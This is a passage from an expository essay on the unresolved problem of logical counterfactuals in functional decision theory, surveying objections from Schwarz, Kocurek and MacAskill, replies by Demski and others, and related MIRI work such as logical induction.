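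Kocurek acknowledges that his account is "not a complete theory of counterpossibles", that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and that in a sense the problem lingers. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial and error which graphs or orderings earn them the most in typical scenarios. That might produce an agent who collects the million. But the designers would have to choose the scenarios and decide how to score them, and an agent trained mostly against accurate predictors would learn different dependencies from one trained on lesion cases.

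### What the function does elsewhere

Suppositions are usually about one event, such as a glass falling off a table at noon. A supposition about a function's output isn't limited to any time or place, and Schwarz writes that we have no good models even for *possible* suppositions this general.

His example has two decision problems, P and P′. FDT in fact outputs B in P and B′ in P′. An agent facing P supposes that FDT outputs A there. Under that supposition, does FDT still output B′ in P′? If not, she might choose A in P because of the advantages of doing something other than B′ in P′.

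Assuming that the function's other outputs always stay the same creates a problem that Schwarz doesn't mention. A Newcomb predictor might base her forecast on what the agent did last week, when box A held $999 instead of $1,000. Last week's problem was a different input, so if the function's output on it can't change, neither can the prediction, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. The same problem arises for psychological twins if only one of them notices a crack in the ceiling, because an agent's observations are part of the input.

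Schwarz's case *Procreation* depends on this question. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up worse off than a CDT agent, who takes his own existence for granted.

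A defender of FDT replied in the comments that the father couldn't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that he had written only that the son has *reason to believe* it was the same choice. He added that he was willing to be corrected but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case, not "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". Nobody can do that at present, because the father and son have different beliefs, so they give the function different inputs, and FDT has no rule for whether the two outputs change together.

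Another reader of Schwarz's blog suggested a more practical example. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit carries out whatever command at least two of them give. An autopilot that follows CDT expects the other two to outvote it. It therefore assigns the same value to turning left and turning right, and has no basis for steering.

FDT looks much better here, since a change in the shared program's output would change all three votes. But the autopilots give commands many times a second in almost identical circumstances. If supposing that they turn left now means supposing they also turned left at every similar moment in the past, the imagined flight no longer matches the instrument readings. For this reason, the reader expected the plane to crash. Schwarz came to see the point, though he wanted a simpler scenario to confirm it.

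An engineer could avoid the crash by drawing a graph in which the other two votes change and the earlier commands don't. She would be relying on what she knows about aircraft, as FDT's defenders rely on what they know about predictors and lesions. Kocurek doesn't discuss this objection separately, but it is part of the question he leaves open about which interpretations are reasonable. The candidates include an interpretation on which f differs for a single input and one on which f is a different procedure altogether.

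### The kind of agent who chooses A

Schwarz asked why an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary possibility. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he didn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT and stays certain of it whatever she supposes. Schwarz guessed that they had a reason, but complained that they didn't give it.

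Kocurek turns this suggestion into a distinction between two readings of "my decision function". The phrase "if the tallest person in the room were under five feet" has a similar ambiguity. If the tallest person is Anna, who is six feet tall, the phrase might mean that Anna is much shorter than she really is, or that the room contains only short people and Anna may not be there.

"If my decision function output two-box" is ambiguous in the same way. On the fixed reading, it is about the particular function that I actually have, which Kocurek calls δ. Since δ has its outputs necessarily, the supposition is impossible. On the loose reading, it is about whatever function I have in the imagined situation, which he writes as δ̂. I could have reasoned differently, so this supposition is possible and Lewis's account of counterfactuals applies to it. (Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto*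 readings.)

Kocurek argues that the loose reading is enough to get the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had been a one-boxer, the predictor would very likely have foreseen it and filled the box. In Death in Damascus, if she had been someone who flees to Aleppo, Death's book would have listed Aleppo. In the smoking lesion problem, her way of deciding doesn't cause the brain lesion, so she may as well smoke.

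He also thinks the loose reading suits humans better. Most of us don't know which function describes our decisions, and there is little point in asking what would follow if δ had a different output unless we are certain that δ is ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected the similar idea of asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, because they thought the prediction would stay the same. That is true only if she switches functions after the prediction. If she had always reasoned differently, the predictor would have studied a different sort of person, and the prediction would have changed through ordinary causation. Kocurek and Schwarz seem to be right about this version of Newcomb's problem.

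The two readings have the same consequences for an agent who meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P( δ̂ = δ || δ̂ outputs a ) = P( δ̂ = δ || δ outputs a ) = 1

The double bar means "on the supposition that". In words, the agent is certain that she would still have her actual function if her function, whichever it was, output a, and also if δ itself output a.

This removes the difference because each supposition makes the other certain. On the loose supposition, her function, whichever it is, outputs a. By the condition, that function is still δ, so δ outputs a. On the fixed supposition, δ outputs a. By the condition, δ is still her function, so her function outputs a. Given a few modest assumptions, the agent should then expect the same results from both suppositions, and she can no longer avoid the impossible one.

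The condition is strong. There are possible situations in which an agent's function outputs a, namely those in which she has a different function. An agent who meets the condition ignores all of these and considers instead an impossible situation in which she has the same function but it gives a different output. Kocurek notes that this violates Daniel Nolan's well-known principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

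He thinks few people meet this condition. Someone might learn her decision function through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents that can read their own source code more plausibly meet the condition, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory for agents of this kind. Kocurek concludes that the problem of counterpossibles mainly concerns these agents, and that FDT's supporters still have to solve it for them.

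### An agent who is certain of her algorithm

An agent can know her own algorithm without meeting Kocurek's condition. A man who is certain that he was born in Oslo can still consider how his life would have gone had he been born in Rome. Likewise, an agent who has read all her source code can consider what would have happened if the programmer had written a different line. She faces the impossible supposition only if she also holds her algorithm fixed when she imagines other choices.

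So an agent who is certain of her own algorithm can still use the loose reading. If the predictor inspected her code, that reading implies, as FDT does, that she should take one box. But its answers sometimes differ from FDT's, most clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Kocurek doesn't discuss.

On the fixed reading, both twins run δ, so if δ output "cooperate", both would cooperate. On the loose reading, the agent imagines that *she* had a different function. Her twin is a separate person with a separate brain. If one identical twin had learned Polish, her sister would not necessarily have learned it too. The probability that the twin cooperates therefore stays the same, so defecting is worth $1,000 more and the agent defects, as CDT recommends.

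Being unsure which function they share doesn't help her. *Learning* that she cooperates would make her expect her twin to cooperate, but Kocurek's formula for FDT, like his formula for CDT, uses what would be true rather than what she would learn. She could consider only situations in which the two remain exact twins. She would then cooperate, but only because she had assumed from the start that her twin's function must change with hers.

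Schwarz and a commenter worked out a story that separates the readings even more sharply. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9 and convinces him of the following. Before paying him, she had read the FDT paper and worked out that returning the $9 would be the right choice under FDT. This amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have given him.

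On the fixed reading, Fred ends up with $11 if FDT prescribes returning the $9, but he received only $10 if it prescribes keeping the $9, so he returns it. On the loose reading, Alice would have read the same paper and paid $20 whatever kind of agent Fred was, because she was thinking about FDT and not about him, so he keeps the $9.

Many people will prefer the loose reading's answer here. Its answer in *Procreation* is also easier to accept, since the son no longer imagines that his father chose differently. But the loose reading fails to recommend cooperation between twins for the same reason. In each case, someone else's behaviour depends on the function but not on the agent. FDT's supporters can't use the loose reading to escape Schwarz's counterexample and still recommend cooperation between twins, unless they add a rule for when other people's functions change with the agent's.

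### Replacing the function everywhere

Chris Leong had already sketched a scheme that falls between Kocurek's two readings in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). To consider an output that a function f doesn't have, he finds a similar function, f′, that really has it, rather than supposing that f does. He then puts f′ in place of f in the agent and in every process that subjunctively depends on her decision. The result is a consistent description of a world, which he calls a "raw counterfactual".

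This works well for exact copies. Both twins now run f′, so both cooperate, and the supposition is not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that an agent who imagines all her predictors responding to a different function is "right back to where we started", but that seems too pessimistic for copies.

But Leong's method needs a list of the processes in which to replace f, and he describes the problem of logical counterfactuals as working out that list. A predictor with only a rough model of the agent may not contain f at all, which leaves nothing to replace. He also says that f′ must resemble f in ways he hasn't yet stated. This leaves open whether f′ differs from f on a single input or on thousands, which is the question Schwarz raised about P and P′.

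Leong argues that whether one thing depends on another is partly a matter of what the agent knows. In one of his examples, two people each choose A or B. A predictor can tell each of them either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice as they do, and she knows that both will choose A whichever message they hear. Someone who hears the first message treats the other's choice as settled, while someone who hears the second treats it as linked to her own. If the two people received different messages, only one of them would see a link.

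He proposes a kind of deliberate forgetting for agents who know their own source code. An agent who can work out what she will do has only one option consistent with her knowledge, so she has no real decision to make unless she sets aside some of what she knows. In the five-and-ten problem, she forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. She then can't prove that she leaves the $10, so no spurious proof can arise. Leong regards playing chicken with the universe as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten.

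This agent deliberately gives up Kocurek's Counterfactual Robustness, since she knows which algorithm she has but ignores it while she compares her options. It still has to be decided how much she should forget. Leong imagines an agent who will get a second choice, between $1,000 and $2,000 if she one-boxes and between nothing and $10 million if she two-boxes. If she has forgotten that she prefers more money to less, she can't tell what two-boxing is worth. He suggests that she choose a complete plan for all the decisions at once.

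The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is harder. Leong has the agent forget both her decision and that she can see a full box. Two consistent possibilities remain. Either she one-boxes and finds a million, or she two-boxes and finds an empty box, and the first is better.

However, Leong's reason for having the agent forget what she sees is that a perfect predictor leaves only one option consistent with it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can consistently see a full box and take both. She then has no need to forget anything, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. To recommend one-boxing here too, Leong would need another reason for her to ignore the full box, and Schwarz thinks there isn't one. Leong calls his exploration "mainly informal" and leaves general techniques to future work.

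### Replies from FDT's defenders

Most commenters who defended FDT under Schwarz's post argued about its verdicts. One wrote in 2019 that the cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible, because a perfect blackmailer would never target someone who refuses. Schwarz replied that his predictors are very reliable but not perfect, so an FDT agent can face one. Another reader passed on an argument from LessWrong that a person who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

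In 2022, a defender of FDT accused Schwarz of major mistakes. The defender argued that if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people without predicting them at all, FDT does recommend paying when the demand is small enough, and the theory gives the threshold. Schwarz agreed, but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusing some reliable blackmailers even $1. He added that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason why the theory wasn't gaining support among academic philosophers.

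The same defender compared thought experiments to automatic software tests. He proposed writing the decision theory as a program, giving it each problem as input and scoring the strategy it outputs. He claimed that FDT passes all such tests and that other theories don't. Schwarz objected that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that FDT is "still only a sketch", whereas CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations.

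He might have been slightly too generous to CDT. In another post, *Why would you do that?*, he admits to one worry about CDT, which is how to spell it out exactly. Like FDT, CDT requires the agent to suppose that she makes a choice, and its supporters disagree about what that involves. But their competing versions of CDT are exact, so a programmer could write down any of them and test it. To test FDT in the same way, the programmer would have to supply a dependency graph with every problem.

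## William MacAskill's "promissory note" objection and Abram Demski's reply

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that FDT recommends nothing definite, even in Newcomb's problem, unless someone supplies a dependency graph. He wrote the critique quickly, at Carl Shulman's suggestion, to help explain why many people on LessWrong take FDT seriously while academic decision theorists don't. He asked readers to take it as a sign of respect for FDT's developers, but called the problems he found "fatal to FDT in its current form".

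MacAskill writes P(S † A) for the probability that S would occur if the agent's algorithm were to output A in her present situation. He adds that he isn't claiming it is clear what this means. He and Schwarz share an objection about probability, but three of his other objections concern what the dagger could mean.

Abram Demski of MIRI had commented on a draft. He posted those comments under the published critique, along with a shorter reply.

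### A predictor who knows only your nationality

FDT's supporters usually imagine a predictor who simulates the agent, but MacAskill describes one whose only information about the agent is whether she is Scottish or English. This predictor believes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box.

1. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function.
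2. A predictor who looks up a nationality isn't running that function, a similar function or any representation of it.
3. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is therefore only correlated with the agent's choice, and she should take both boxes.
4. Most ways of predicting people resemble this one. A predictor could also go by what the agent did in the past, or paint a box in her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind.
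5. So FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT.

MacAskill considers the reply that the prediction might subjunctively depend on the choice anyway. He answers that nobody can assess this claim without an account of the counterfactuals, so he calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

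The missing account can affect which boxes an agent should take. Suppose the predictor fills box B for members of any nation in which most people one-box. In one possible graph, a Scottish agent's nationality determines the prediction, and no arrow leads from her decision function to the prediction. With this graph, she takes both boxes. But someone could also draw an arrow from her function to the choices of other Scots, because some of them reason as she does. Their choices determine what most Scots do, and therefore what the predictor expects of her. With that arrow, she may do better to take only box B.

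Demski thought this kind of dependence was quite plausible. In his example, 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale has something to do with why the agent two-boxes. If she one-boxed, those 10% might one-box too, though he granted this might not be enough to change the prediction.

Suppose 45% of Scots one-box. If another 10% would switch to one-boxing along with her, one-boxers would be a majority and box B would be full. If only 4% would switch, it would be empty. FDT has no rule for deciding whether the right figure is 10%, 4% or zero. The figure matters even if she thinks a majority is unlikely, because with the usual prizes, one-boxing breaks even if it makes box B just 0.1 percentage points more likely to be full.

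Other defenders of FDT gave different answers. One commenter thought two-boxing was obviously right, because the agent's nationality determines what is in the box. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replied that the agent should one-box if the predictor relies on features that her decision controls, and two-box otherwise. Vaniver added that "the difficulty is all in moving from the English description of the problem" to the graph, the same difficulty MacAskill had raised.

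The last step of MacAskill's argument is weaker. An agent who knows that she is Scottish and how the predictor works learns almost nothing about box B from her own choice. So even under EDT she should take both boxes, and it is hard to see why that would be a mistake. MacAskill writes that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions, but it does seem to depend on that when the predictor only checked the agent's passport.

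Demski also conceded that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, and he was happy to treat the problem as an extra requirement for a theory of logical counterfactuals. Deferring the problem to that theory may be a sensible way to do research, but it is also what MacAskill meant by a promissory note.

MacAskill doubts that a finished theory would give the answers Yudkowsky and Soares want. He imagines that in the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, the laws of nature are so different that there are no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. If every output except the actual one led to such a world, the actual output would look best whenever its result was better than nothing, so FDT would approve of almost anything the agent did.

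### Partial dependence

MacAskill raises a related objection about cases that fall between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical condition that makes people one-box and also, by a separate route, causes money to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes here. He then adds a person who checks for the condition and puts the money in the box herself. She is making a prediction, so he expects FDT's supporters to switch to one-boxing. But she could be so unsophisticated that she hardly understands what she is doing. FDT's recommendation would therefore have to change at some exact level of sophistication, which MacAskill finds implausible.

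Vaniver answered that adding a person makes no difference unless the condition depends on the agent's decision. Vaniver and Demski also pointed out that sudden changes are normal in decision-making. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, at some point one more penny will make a traveller switch to the other hotel.

The comparison with the traveller works if dependence comes in degrees, because the agent's output could then influence the prediction smoothly more until one-boxing became worthwhile. However, Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as computing the same function, which two processes either do or don't. The traveller can also read both prices, whereas an FDT agent cannot measure how much a crude predictor depends on her.

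### Two calculators

MacAskill then argues that even "the same function" has no definite meaning. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336.

If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that no deeper fact settles whether they run the same algorithm. He thinks the same is true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so she should one-box on one interpretation of the predictor's symbols and two-box on another.

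The example doesn't quite support this conclusion. On either interpretation, both displays depend on the sum of 6288 and 1048, so a different sum would change both, and a person who knew the two conventions could work out how. One commenter made a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the agent outputs "two-box" and her simulation outputs "deux boîtes", she only needs to know that the two outputs correspond.

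MacAskill's more serious worry is that this kind of matching is too easy. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states, and there are many such mappings. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function. In that case, if her function had a different output, that part of the economy would be different too, and she would have to take that into account when choosing a box.

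Demski agreed that a successful account of computation must not have this consequence. He also thought there has to be a fact about which algorithm a process runs, because he needs one for other purposes, such as explaining which physical systems can suffer. This is a fair challenge to someone who thinks minds are computations, but MacAskill can reject that theory of mind, and needing such a fact doesn't tell us what it is.

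A reader replied to the 2026 essay on Bentham's Bulldog by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, whose account of when a physical system implements a computation is meant to exclude accidental matches. The reader thought that, by this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Chalmers's account may well solve the problem of exact copies, but we couldn't use it to determine whether anything in the passport checker's head depends on the agent.

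### "Partly by design"

In his shorter reply, Demski writes that, as he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories. It was meant to illustrate the critical points without making too many commitments, so its vagueness was "partly by design".

Yudkowsky and Soares, not Demski, wrote the 2017 paper, and they present FDT in it as one new theory whose followers do better than those of CDT and EDT. Only the particular theories under an umbrella term can outperform other theories, and each would need its own counterfactuals. The family also had its own name, "logical decision theory". Demski himself found the usage awkward, describing FDT as "kind of a weird umbrella term" that is also, more specifically, supposed to use graphs.

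Yudkowsky and Soares didn't leave the main gap deliberately. They used a graph only because they couldn't define the operation they wanted. Demski's explanation is more convincing for other choices they left open, such as whether an agent selects single actions or whole policies.

### A precise criterion for toy problems

Demski also argued that UDT makes the important points more concretely. MacAskill had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in several ways, including what FDT agents earn over their lives, what they would earn on average if a dilemma were repeated, and how they fare in worlds other than their own. Demski instead ranks policies only by their expected value according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything.

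MacAskill objected that the criterion would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He thought the criterion would still tell her to order avocado. Demski replied that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "order avocado", even by her original beliefs. This answers the objection, because a policy can take observations into account.

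For problems with a single decision-maker, the criterion can be exact. A tree represents the problem, with branches for chance events and for the agent's choices. Her policy must do the same thing at all points where she has the same information. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulator, she chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the boxes, and she can't tell which is which. One-boxing at both points yields $1,000,000, while two-boxing at both yields $1,000. Comparing these policies doesn't require supposing a mathematical falsehood, because the tree includes both as possibilities.

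Demski thought the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not including a setting like this, in which its claim of success could be exact. He was probably right, because the tree would have shown philosophers that the criterion makes sense even though the theory is incomplete.

But whoever draws the tree has already decided that what happens in the simulator's computer is one of the agent's own choices. If the predictor only checks passports, the tree could contain one choice, two, or perhaps one for every Scot who read the fairy tale. This version of UDT must therefore be given a tree, just as FDT must be given a dependency graph. Demski acknowledges that this version doesn't handle logical uncertainty or multiple players, and where it doesn't apply, UDT needs the same counterfactual as FDT.

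Demski also mentions modal UDT, a toy theory that defines alternative possibilities by what an agent can prove. It is fully specified, even though its agent will take only one action. But it belongs with the proof-searching agents of 2010 to 2015 and doesn't use the graphs that FDT requires. He reports that such theories also fail in some cases where an agent can simulate the predictor. So a precise theory similar to FDT is possible, but it may not give the recommendations that made FDT attractive.

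### Are priors just as indeterminate?

Demski compares logical counterfactuals with prior probabilities. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective. He suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective too, and that an agent has them in the same way she has beliefs. He then partly withdraws the comparison, because "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

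Disagreements about priors also differ in kind from disagreements about logical counterfactuals. Suppose one person expects a coin to land heads 30% of the time and another expects 70%, and each gives this opinion the weight of ten tosses. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they expect heads 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, so their priors hardly matter any more. If they disagree instead about what a predictor would have done had a function given an output that it can't give, it is unclear what observation should bring them closer together.

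Making the counterfactuals subjective would also weaken FDT's claims about Newcomb's problem, because its supporters would need another reason to call an agent mistaken when its graph has no arrow to the prediction.

### Does CDT owe the same debt?

Demski repeats Yudkowsky's argument that CDT also takes its causal structure as given, and he adds an example in which a robot plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. He suggests that the robot will more easily infer that it controls the simulation than discover that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

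That seems right if the robot only watches what happens, because the simulation always does what the robot does. But if each sometimes acts on its own random number, their choices will sometimes differ, and the robot can discover that its action has no effect on the simulation's. Demski himself says that a method that found logical dependence this way would do so by "unprincipled accident".

Demski finds the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals so grave that it seems "damning, provided one can avoid the difficulty in some other approach", but he doesn't think anyone can. EDT has to handle agents who can prove what they will do. CDT faces the difficulty too, he argues, because physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event ultimately means supposing different mathematics.

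A commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by its state and by rules for how the state changes. We can change the state and apply the same rules, which gives a well-defined causal counterfactual without changing any mathematics. Demski agreed and wrote that he no longer endorsed the argument. He didn't withdraw his conclusion, but he had lost his main reason for thinking CDT faces the problem too. His defence of FDT depended on the problem being unavoidable.

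### Bomb

In MacAskill's case *Bomb*, an agent chooses between a free left-hand box and a right-hand box that costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, has left a note explaining that she simulated the agent, foresaw that he would take the right-hand box, and therefore put a bomb in the left-hand one. According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take the left-hand box and burn to death.

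To get this recommendation, MacAskill assumes that if the agent's algorithm had output "left", the simulation would have output "left" too. He rejects this assumption in his discussion of the calculators, where he says that even a simulator may or may not be running the agent's algorithm. If he is right there, FDT doesn't recommend burning. The two objections are compatible only as a dilemma. FDT's supporters can either insist that the simulation's output would clearly change with the agent's and accept the recommendation to burn, or leave the question open and have no recommendation.

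MacAskill goes further and claims that FDT "in any form" will break the rule that someone who is certain of the results should choose the best one. This claim is too strong because it assumes he knows what the missing theory of counterfactuals will imply. His objection is stronger against defenders who accept that FDT breaks this rule.

Demski defends taking the left-hand box, and his reasoning doesn't require logical counterfactuals. Judged by the prior probabilities, an agent who would take that box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, and otherwise saves $100. The policy is worthwhile unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. He compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses an excellent bet and then complains that it was irrational. Another commenter pointed out that the result depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand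 box, a real agent who sees the bomb has different information and can pay the $100 without changing the prediction.

### The argument in 2026

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog restated MacAskill's case, quoting his calculator and Bomb examples. Bentham's Bulldog also called FDT "a collection of suggestions" and added several arguments about its undefined logical counterfactuals.

One possible repair is for an agent to use ordinary conditional probabilities but count only the effects on other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so the agent would still smoke. The essay answers with a case in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Under the repair, the agent wouldn't smoke, even though smoking still has no effect on her health. This seems a decisive objection to the repair. FDT's supporters still need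 a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as two people making the same jokes, and that isn't just a measure of how often their decisions agree.

Another, less successful argument concerns an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a defector who was psychologically identical to her until the game began. If she defects, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they seem to be running different algorithms, so she should have defected. But whether two people compute the same function is a fact about how they would respond to every input, and her choice doesn't create that fact. If they do compute the same function and have the same information, one can't cooperate while the other defects.

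The essay concludes that there is "literally no situation" in which anyone can derive an answer from FDT. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, which covers the exact twin and the perfect simulator. The essay also corrects an earlier claim that Levinstein, Soares's co-author, had adopted FDT.

One LessWrong reader tried to show that an agent can recognise a copy of itself by proof. He imagined playing against a twin in a room of a different colour, whose program is written in a language identical to his own except that capital and small letters are swapped. If his own program cooperates, he can take the record of that computation, swap the colours and the letters, and get a valid record of his twin cooperating, without anyone having to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same. This is a good answer to the calculators, but it requires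 a systematic translation between the two programs, which nobody has for an agent and a perceptive stranger.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's recommendations and leaves the undefined counterfactuals to "a pro decision theorist". It mainly considers problems in which a predictor perfectly simulates the agent, so two instances of FDT with the same input must give the same output. Even then, the agent needs to know which problems she might be in.

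The author gives an example in reply to a comment. Suppose that an ordinary Newcomb's problem has prizes of $1 and $1,000, and that in a different problem someone will receive $1 billion if a simulation of her takes both boxes in the ordinary one. If an agent might be that simulation, and cares equally about both cases, she should take both boxes. The author concludes that one has to specify a set of possible problems and their weights before asking what FDT recommends in any of them. This requirement is reasonable, but it adds another input to FDT.

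Another commenter raised the case of a selfish traveller whom a driver will rescue only if he expects her to pay later. Yudkowsky and Soares count this case as one of FDT's successes. The commenter argued that a traveller following FDT wouldn't pay a *human* driver, because he judges her by things like her facial expression and is "nowhere close" to running her algorithm. Someone else suggested that a human driver might still predict a human traveller quite well, and the commenter replied that accuracy isn't what matters in FDT. They disagreed about this standard case because neither could say how much the driver's judgment depends on the traveller's decision.

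### Replacing sameness with a test

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question of whether two algorithms are the same. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends and the expected value of following it. She then looks for an isomorphism, a way to relabel the inputs and outputs of her own decision process so that it matches some other process in the world. For the two calculators, the relabelling reverses the sign. She adopts a policy based on this match if, after accounting for the probability that the match isn't real, the policy's expected value is higher than that of CDT's recommendation.

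The evidence can come from reading both programs, from trying many inputs to see whether the processes ever diverge, or from randomised trials of a predictor. The agent finds a match and one-boxes if the predictor simulates her, but finds no match and follows CDT if it relies on a gene or a passport. This also answers the US economy example, because no one has found a match with the economy that an agent could use.

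This is a clear improvement as a practical guide, but the procedure has a flaw if taken literally. Suppose the agent faces a perfect simulator and is already 99.95% sure that box B is full. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000,500, more than the $1,000,000 she expects from one-boxing, so she takes both boxes. She should compare the two actions under the same assumption about the match.

A harder problem is that the agent evaluates each policy by assuming that choosing it also determines what the matching process does. This is a logical counterfactual, though limited to processes that have passed a test. No test can show what the predictor would have done if the agent's function had given a different output for the same input.

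The Scots example shows how much is still left to judgment. The essay says that a Scot who one-boxes against the passport checker is mistaken, and that Scots who realise this will collect both prizes. But if they all realise it and the checker keeps her statistics up to date, she will stop filling their boxes. Each Scot therefore has to judge whether to treat her compatriots' reasoning as a match for her own, which is the question Demski raised with the fairy tale.

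### Advice about commitments

MacAskill proposed a "global" CDT that would keep part of FDT's appeal without its counterfactuals. It uses causal reasoning to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts. It can imply that defecting is the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can recognise cooperators and choose to deal with them. Demski replied that one could also evaluate an algorithm's output for given inputs, which would bring back FDT's recommendations. But this works only if changing the output also changes what a predictor does, so it again relies on the logical counterfactuals that FDT leaves undefined.

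In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied prefers a single principle: an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act. He separates the question of when she should decide from the question of which counterfactuals she should use, and says his proposal addresses only the first.

Ordinary causal counterfactuals would be enough for some of these commitments. If an agent commits to one-boxing before a predictor studies her, the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It can't cause her to be Scottish, so against the passport checker she commits to taking both boxes. This theory, which people on LessWrong call "son-of-CDT", gives answers as definite as CDT's. But her commitment has no effect on a prediction that someone made last year, or on a twin who already exists, so she two-boxes in the first case and defects in the second,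 contrary to FDT. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting humans accurately enough for the older predictions to matter. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the case of the twin.

He also suggests that commitments based on EDT would "just work". They would make the agent cooperate with her twin, but if she made them before learning whether she had a gene for two-boxing, she would also commit to one-boxing against a predictor who checks only for the gene, because doing so would be evidence that she lacks it. To match FDT in both cases, she would have to know which correlations to keep, and she can't learn that from a promise to her past self.

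In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Schmied's essay, Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational" to make the recommendations easier to accept. One of his reasons was that he had "little idea what concrete recommendations LessWrong-style decision theory even has".

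## How other MIRI researchers described the problem

Garrabrant, also at MIRI, shared Demski's view that logical counterfactuals were a serious obstacle. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) described two problems for an agent that chooses using logical induction, MIRI's method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical sentences. One is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. The other is that nobody knew how to make the agent choose by the beliefs it held before it worked something out. He believed that both problems were "general enough to transcend that framework". He posted this on 17 April 2017, ten days after Soares's email exchange about FDT and six months before the FDT paper.

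*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what is not understood about agents that are part of the world they act on. It lists logical counterfactuals first among the major open problems in decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant write that optimization is clearly an important part of agency, "but we can't currently say what it ...".

Their chapter on decision theory cites the FDT paper only in footnotes, as background reading, and doesn't offer FDT as a solution. They also describe the difficulty as a confusion about what intelligent agents are doing when they choose, which is hard to reconcile with the FDT paper's remark that it is "technical rather than philosophical".

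### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons someone might not know what a computer will print. She may not know the program's input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the answer, for example because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. She can resolve this second kind of uncertainty just by thinking.

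Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi. If the digit is 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant, Soares and their co-authors treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. While a separate process slowly proves theorems, computer programs called traders buy and sell shares.

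Suppose a share in some sentence costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be certain of collecting $1, even with no information about what the sentence means. If prices allowed this forever, the trader could make unlimited profits. Roughly speaking, a market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the idea as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

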